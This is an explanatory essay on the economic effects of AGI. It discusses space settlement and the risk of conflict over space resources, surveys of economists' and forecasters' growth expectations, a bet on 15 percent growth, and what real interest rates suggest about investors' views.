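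Settlers would also have to recycle their air, water and food almost perfectly. In 1991 eight people began a two-year stay in Biosphere 2, a sealed building in Arizona with its own farm and forest. Oxygen fell from 21 percent of the air to about 14 percent, and the managers had to pump more in. A Mars settlement could do this only if someone had already made spare oxygen.

AGI could design better habitats, and robots could build and test them before anyone moved in. A wheel 450 metres across that turned twice a minute would provide Earth's gravity, which might avoid the problem of children developing in low gravity. But some questions take time to answer however many scientists work on them. Experiments on mice can show within months whether mammals reproduce in low gravity, while finding out whether people grow up healthy in it would take about 20 years. The Weinersmiths would rather do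 the research first and settle many people at once later.

Robots also remove one of the main economic reasons for sending people. Metzger and colleagues cite the physicist Gerard O'Neill, who estimated in the 1980s that an orbiting colony would need more than 10,000 workers to pay for itself. If machines did that work, a company would have no reason to house people there. People might still choose to go, as some now choose to live on remote islands, and a very rich society could easily afford it.

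### Reasons to expand

Space companies earn most of their money from signals and data, which cost almost nothing to send to Earth. Physical goods from space would have to compete with goods produced on Earth. A solar farm in the Sahara can be built without a rocket launch, and even the poorest copper ore on Earth is easier to reach than ore on an asteroid. An industry that had just acquired capable robots would probably expand first into deserts and oceans, where it would have room to double in size several more times.

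If industry doubled every year, though, that room might last only about a decade. A resource that looks worthless when growth is slow could then become valuable within one politician's career. Metzger and colleagues warn that the first country to control a self-expanding space industry could keep its lead permanently. If two countries double their industry every year but one starts five years earlier, its industry will stay 32 times larger than the other's until it runs out of material.

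Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, considers how space resources could help one country produce more than 99 percent of the world's output. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares this with Russia, which used its military technology to expand its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900. In space, a leading country might not have to take anything others were using. It would also already be outside Earth's gravity, while its rivals still had to launch everything from the ground.

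But the contest might end before anybody needed to expand into space. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that Earth has room for so much growth that one country could gain a decisive lead without leaving it. Another points out that the post's scenario requires self-replicating industry, which would set off a race on Earth too. Humanity's energy use would have to double 13 times, an 8,000-fold increase, to match all the sunlight reaching Earth. This supports the view that the contest could be decided here, though nobody would want to use all that sunlight for industry.

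Armstrong and Sandberg argue that expansion doesn't require everyone to want it. Some groups might want to spread life or religion, and others to escape a government. That government might then send probes everywhere first to stop them. A civilisation might also expand to survive disasters, or because it feared that someone else would get there first. This is a good argument about the next million years, since a single group that slipped away would be enough. It is weaker for the first decades after AGI, because large rockets are easy to see and only a few governments control their launch sites.

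### Law and the danger of war

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming the Moon or any other body in space, whether by declaring sovereignty or by occupying it. It also makes governments responsible for what their companies do there. The treaty does not make clear who owns what a company digs up. The United States passed a law in 2015 allowing its citizens to own and sell resources they extract, and several other countries have since passed similar laws.

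Taking a few tonnes of lunar ice might fit within these rules, but taking Mercury apart would leave none of it for anyone else to use. The treaty has no enforcement body, and a country can leave with one year's notice. It could therefore slow down a company that needed a licence much more than a government that thought its survival was at stake.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expansion into space would make human extinction more likely. Technology that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it, and settlements on different worlds might become enemies with little in common. Interstellar launchers would add to the danger, because one kilogram travelling at half the speed of light carries as much energy as a 3-megaton nuclear bomb. Deudney concludes that people should give up large-scale settlement for the foreseeable future.

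His argument gives people a reason not to expand, but does not show that they would hold back. Fear of a rival's weapons could equally make a government hurry to expand first, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's scenario. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends agreeing on how to divide resources in space before anyone can reach them. If a treaty clearly banned exclusive claims, other countries would be more likely to act against an offender while they were still strong enough to do so.

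### Why valuing expansion need not mean hurrying

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that the stars in our local supercluster, a group of thousands of galaxies, could support so many people that at least 100 trillion potential lives are lost for each second that settlement is delayed. People who think that settling the universe would be enormously valuable may therefore seem to have the strongest reason to rush.

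Bostrom nevertheless concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay in settling them would waste only a tiny part of their potential value, whereas extinction would waste all of it. By his estimate, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

For example, if the resources would last a billion years, waiting a century before expanding would lose one ten-millionth of the total. If the wait raised the chance of success from 80 to 81 percent, the gain would be more than 100,000 times as large as the loss. Waiting also carries risks, but the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that a natural disaster will wipe out humanity in a given century at only about 1 in 10,000. The more serious question is whether people would use the time to make expansion safer.

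The argument also depends on counting the lives of people who do not yet exist. Someone who cares only about people alive today has more reason to hurry if faster progress could cure those people's diseases or lengthen their lives. But most of those benefits would come from medicine and wealth on Earth, and would not require expansion into space.

Bostrom's reasoning applies to humanity as a whole. A government that expected a rival to claim the solar system would still worry, even if settling other galaxies could be delayed. Forethought has suggested that claims in space could become part of a wider bargain between the United States and China, even if no space race ever starts. Such a bargain would be easiest to reach early, while neither country could be sure of winning.

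## What experts, forecasters and markets expect

Nobody has seen an economy with AGI, so every forecast of its effects rests partly on judgement. Researchers have asked economists, AI researchers and the public for their forecasts, while other people have bet money or looked for evidence in bond prices. Most economists expect single-digit growth even if AI becomes extremely capable, but several prominent people at AI companies expect 10 percent a year or much more.

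### What economists expect if AI improves quickly

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of very accurate predictions, and 401 members of the American public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average to complete. It asked about the American economy in 2030 and 2050, and described three levels that AI might reach by 2030:

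- Slow progress: AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- Moderate progress: AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days. Robots wash dishes as fast as people, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- Rapid progress: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days and outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer service agents. Robots can help in any home or factory.

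An ability counted only if AI could perform it as cheaply and reliably as a person. On average, economists gave slow progress a 39 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. The table shows each group's median forecasts for rapid progress. Labour participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62 percent in early 2026.

| Group | Yearly growth, 2025–2029 | Yearly growth, 2045–2049 | 80% range for 2045–2049 | Labour participation, 2050 |
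|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% | 54.6% |
| Public | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% | 57.7% |

Weighing all three scenarios, economists expected growth of 2.5 percent a year in both periods. In the rapid scenario, they attributed roughly half of the fall in participation to AI, or about 10 million jobs. Most of the rest comes from an ageing population. These would be large changes, but America has grown at a similar rate before, averaging about 4 percent a year from 1951 to 1973. No group's median growth forecast was close to 30 percent a year.

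The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, reports in a summary of the same name that many economists pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned the time needed to build power stations and data centres, or expected trade wars and an ageing population to offset some of the gains. The respondents with the highest growth forecasts expected AI to make major scientific breakthroughs. Some of them doubted that American GDP would still be a useful measure, since it is unclear whether it would include production in space.

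The sample has weaknesses. Karger and colleagues invited almost 4,900 experts and ended up with 121. Only two of the 69 economists came from their list of very well-known ones. Giving more weight to underrepresented kinds of economist changed the results little, but it cannot correct for a greater interest in AI among those willing to spend eight hours on the questions.

### Disagreement about AI or about economics

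Cunningham argued that people disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variation in economists' forecasts by source. For growth up to 2030, about 84 percent came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16 percent from disagreement about growth at a given level of AI, and only 0.3 percent from disagreement about which level AI would reach. For labour participation in 2050, disagreement about the outcome at a given level of AI accounted for 40 percent, and disagreement about which level AI would reach accounted for 0.2 percent.

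The economists' median forecasts help explain why AI progress mattered so little. They expected growth of 2.0 percent a year up to 2030 with slow progress, 2.6 percent with moderate progress and 3.3 percent with rapid progress. An economist with these forecasts who moved 20 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress would raise their overall growth forecast by only about a quarter of a percentage point. The economists differed by more than that about growth under rapid progress, where the middle half of their forecasts ranged from 2.9 to 4.5 percent.

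For someone who expected 50 percent growth after rapid progress, the same change in probability would raise the forecast by almost ten points. AI progress therefore plays a small role here because these economists believe that even very capable AI would change growth little, and its role in the wider dispute may be different. But the forecasts are good evidence that the dispute is partly about economics. Economists who had to assume very capable AI still expected growth of 3.5 percent, while Cunningham expects output to double every year.

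In February 2026, members of a newer panel considered rapid progress more likely than respondents to the main survey had, but their economic forecasts were much the same.

### Whether respondents took the rapid scenario literally

Cunningham objects that the rapid scenario is close to his definition of AGI. It also describes AI in 2030, which leaves twenty years for further progress before 2050, the last date forecast. Yet economists expected growth only about 1.5 percentage points higher than with slow progress. Some people have told him that the forecasts are moderate because AGI could either raise or lower GDP. He replies that if this were the reason, economists would have given much lower figures for the worst cases. Their median 10th-percentile forecast for growth up to 2030 was slightly higher with rapid progress (1.2 percent) than without any assumption about AI (1.0 percent).

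The scenario falls short of AGI because AI surpasses people at most tasks, but not all. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a few essential tasks that still need people could keep growth moderate. Karger and colleagues also told respondents that regulation and social norms might delay the use of AI. A respondent could therefore accept the whole scenario and still forecast moderate growth.

Other answers suggest that many economists imagined weaker AI than the one described. Even with rapid progress, they expected generative AI to assist with only 24 percent of working hours in 2030 and 62 percent in 2050. They expected unemployment to be 6 percent and office and professional jobs to keep their share of the labour force, at 20 to 21 percent. It is hard to see why employers would keep so many office workers for twenty years after AI had become better than them at most tasks and no more expensive.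 Assuming rapid progress also did not clearly change which occupations economists expected to grow by 2030.

In their written explanations, respondents who departed from the scenario mostly assumed that AI would get better at thinking faster than robots got better at physical work, so some of them were in effect forecasting the results of a cognitive-only AGI. Karger and colleagues add that the survey displayed charts of past data, which may have drawn people towards familiar numbers. The 3.5 percent forecast is therefore good evidence of what economists expect from very capable AI that firms adopt at a normal speed, but much weaker evidence of what they expect from plentiful AGI with robots.

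### How the wording of a question changes the answer

AI researchers have given even more puzzling answers. In late 2023 the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them, and their median estimate was that AI would outperform people at every task by 2047. Others in the survey, who were asked about jobs instead of tasks, did not expect machines to be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people until 2116.

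The questions about tasks and jobs both concerned what would be feasible, and told people to ignore adoption. The two dates were 69 years apart, though they should have been close together, because a job consists of tasks and a machine that was better and cheaper at every task could also do every job. Perhaps thinking about a particular job, such as surgery, reminds people of obstacles they overlook when thinking about tasks in general. AI Impacts has also found that researchers give earlier dates when asked for the year in which something becomes 50 percent likely than when asked how likely it is by a certain year.

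The estimates can also change quickly. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, report that the median forecast for when AI could do every task was 2061 in the first survey and about the same in 2022. It then moved more than a decade closer in little over a year, after ChatGPT appeared. The 2023 survey, the latest of the series that Karger and colleagues cite, is now mainly of historical interest because its respondents had not seen AI agents finish a day's work alone.

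A survey of the public shows a similar effect. For the Anthropic Institute's scenario paper, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults when AI would be able to do eight cognitive tasks of increasing difficulty, how widely people would use it and how much it would raise productivity. They also asked whether AI would replace workers or help them, and how long displaced workers would take to find new jobs. Rather than relying on people's own GDP forecasts, they entered the median answers into the paper's model. The results were close to its "substantial" scenario, in which growth reaches 5.4 percent a year and cognitive employment in 2030 is 4 percent lower than without AI.

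When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public directly about growth, the median forecast up to 2030 was 2.4 percent. The two growth figures cover different periods, and a combination of median answers may not match any one person's views. But people's expectations of AI may also imply faster growth than they would predict when asked directly.

### Company leaders and economists

People at AI companies often predict much faster growth. Moll and Imas quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, in a post that Elon Musk endorsed.

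Most economists' estimates are far lower. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects published estimates of how much AI would add to yearly growth, including 0.07 percentage points from Daron Acemoglu, 0.25 to 0.6 from the OECD and 1.5 from Goldman Sachs. The Kent Clark Center's *AI and Growth* describes a poll of leading US economists in which 46 percent agreed that AI would substantially raise growth in income per person over ten years, 47 percent were uncertain and 8 percent disagreed. Even economists who expect a large effect may have a modest figure in mind. Olivier Blanchard, a European panellist, thought it more likely than not that AI would add at least half a percentage point to yearly productivity growth.

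Many of the low estimates are about AI that falls short of AGI. Acemoglu starts from a finding that AI could affect 20 percent of American tasks, and assumes that firms will profitably automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. With labour savings of 27 percent on each task, total factor productivity rises by only 0.7 percent over the decade. If AI could do every task with the same savings, his method would still give a rise of only about 15 percent, because it leaves out continued investment in machine workers, the main reason for explosive growth in other models.

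Some of the high figures are model outputs rather than forecasts. Epoch AI's GATE model produces growth of 30 percent a year, but its lead author, Ege Erdil, has said he does not expect US growth to average that much over the next ten years.

Leaders of AI companies see new systems before anyone else, so they know more about what AI can do than about hospitals or construction. They also raise money from investors who hope for enormous returns. Moll and Imas suggest that people in the industry may extrapolate from their own surroundings to the whole economy. The AI experts in Karger and colleagues' survey, some of whom worked at these companies, expected only 5.3 percent growth by the late 2040s even with rapid AI progress. The best-known predictions may therefore not be typical of the field.

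Leaders' warnings about jobs have also changed. In 2025 Amodei suggested that AI could raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within five years. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* reports that by July 2026 he was describing automation more as a way to multiply productivity than as a threat to jobs. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind still predicts that AGI will bring a transformation ten times as large as the Industrial Revolution and ten times as fast.

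That month, more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed "We Must Act Now", a statement coordinated by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. It said that AI could become "radically more powerful" within ten years and cause a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in much less time. Acemoglu and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark both signed. They could agree because the statement describes only what AI may do and gives no probabilities or detailed policies. So even economists who expect small effects think a very large one is plausible enough to prepare for.

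### A bet on 15 percent growth

In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), William MacAskill and two others bet that American real GDP per person will rise by at least 15 percent within a year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho bet that it will not. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a recovery from a deep recession would not be enough. The population figure must exclude AI systems, even if official statistics start to include them.

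MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll's side. At those odds, MacAskill's side gains on average only if the chance of such growth is above 20 percent. Five people with opposing views agreed to these odds, so the 20 percent figure is much less informative than a price in a market with thousands of traders.

The bet also depends on both when AGI arrives and how it affects growth. Someone who saw a 40 percent chance that AGI would come early enough, and a 50 percent chance that it would then produce 15 percent growth, would put the chance of both at 20 percent. Slow growth until 2033 would not show whether AGI had not come early enough or had come but not produced that growth.

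People who expect fast growth may also demand better odds before they bet, because an extra $100,000 might matter little to them if the economy were growing by 15 percent a year and their other income had risen too. MacAskill avoids most of this problem by giving any winnings to charity.

### What interest rates should reveal

The same reasoning applies to saving. People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. Chow and colleagues express this with a standard formula, the Ramsey rule:

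r = ρ + g / σ

Here *r* is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), *g* is the growth rate of consumption, ρ is how strongly people prefer to have things sooner, and σ is how willing they are to move consumption from one year to another. With ρ at 1 percent and σ at 1, growth of 1 percent a year implies a real interest rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent implies a rate of 31 percent. Expecting human extinction would also raise rates, because people would have less reason to save.

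Chow and colleagues compared growth forecasts with real interest rates in 89 countries and found support for the rule, since rates were higher where forecasters expected faster growth. In an earlier version of the argument, they concluded from the low rates at the time that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or investors were badly mistaken.

Low rates are much weaker evidence against a moderate chance of explosive growth than against near-certainty. With σ at 1, the price today of a bond that pays one unit of goods in *T* years is

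e^(−ρT) × E[C₀ / C_T]

where C₀ is consumption today, C_T is consumption in year *T*, and E means the average over possible futures. Suppose growth will be 1 percent a year for ten years, after which it either stays there or jumps to 30 percent for the next twenty. The table gives the resulting interest rate on a 30-year bond.

| Chance of the jump to 30% growth | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
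| 0% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 9.5% |
| 100% | 18.8% |

If growth jumped, people would be about 200 times richer by the time the bond paid out, and the payment would mean almost nothing to them. Investors therefore value the bond almost entirely for the futures in which growth stays normal. Even a 20 percent chance of the jump adds less than one percentage point to the interest rate, and many other factors could cause or hide a change of that size.

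### Why real rates have risen

The US government sells bonds whose payments rise with inflation, so their yields directly show the real interest rate. The 30-year yield rose from −0.6 percent at the end of 2021 to 2.91 percent in July 2026, according to *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction* (Richter, 2026). By 23 November it was 3.19 percent, and the 10-year yield was 2.78 percent, about one percentage point higher than a year earlier, according to the German market report *US-Anleihen* (2026).

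Rates have therefore moved in the direction that Chow and colleagues would expect if investors had started to take AGI seriously, but there are more ordinary explanations. Richter points out that the Federal Reserve had pushed the yield below zero by buying a large part of these bonds during the pandemic, and that the yield rose when the purchases ended. Bloomberg's *US 10-Year Yield Set for Historic Run Above 5% on Fed Cycle* (2026) attributes the high yields on ordinary government bonds to inflation, expected rate rises by the Federal Reserve, government deficits and heavy borrowing by companies investing in AI.

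The timing of recent changes in real yields suggests that the Federal Reserve strongly influences them. Another *US-Anleihen* report (2026) describes a rise of a quarter of a percentage point in the 10-year real yield over four trading days in November, as investors prepared for tighter policy. The yield had also reached 4.41 percent in January 2000, when few investors were thinking about AGI. Borrowing for data centres can raise rates even if lenders expect only ordinary growth, because it increases the demand for credit.

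Faster growth might not raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 percent to over 20 percent. People who feared that AGI would take their wages would also have reason to build up safe savings, even if they expected the economy to boom.

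Chow and colleagues acknowledge other exceptions. If AGI kept inventing things that people badly wanted, as Trammell expects, extra money would stay valuable however rich they became, so they would still want to save and interest rates would stay low. Rates would also stay low if people cared only about how much they had compared with others. Share prices are even harder to interpret, because faster growth raises future profits but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today.

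### Forecasts without a precedent

Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitical questions that were resolved within a few years. Nobody has a comparable record on questions about the economy 25 years ahead or about machines that can replace most workers. Chow and colleagues' data have a similar limit because they come from countries that expected ordinary growth. The data support the claim that investors respond to small differences in expected growth, but any conclusion about how they would respond to explosive growth is extrapolation.

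Traders may also have little reason to correct a mistake in bond prices. An investor who is sure that AGI will raise interest rates in 15 years can bet against long-term bonds, but might lose money for most of that time and have to close the position before rates rise. Bond prices therefore depend heavily on what investors think other investors will believe over the next few years.

Forecasts for 2030 will be easier to check. If AI reached the rapid scenario by then, growth near 3 percent would support the economists, while growth above 10 percent would show that their experience of earlier technologies had misled them. If AI did not get that far, their conditional forecasts would remain untested. Until then, it would be more informative if economists expected larger effects from the same level of AI than if they expected that level even sooner. A rise in long-term real interest rates to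 well above their 2000 level would also be more informative, if deficits and the Federal Reserve could not explain it.
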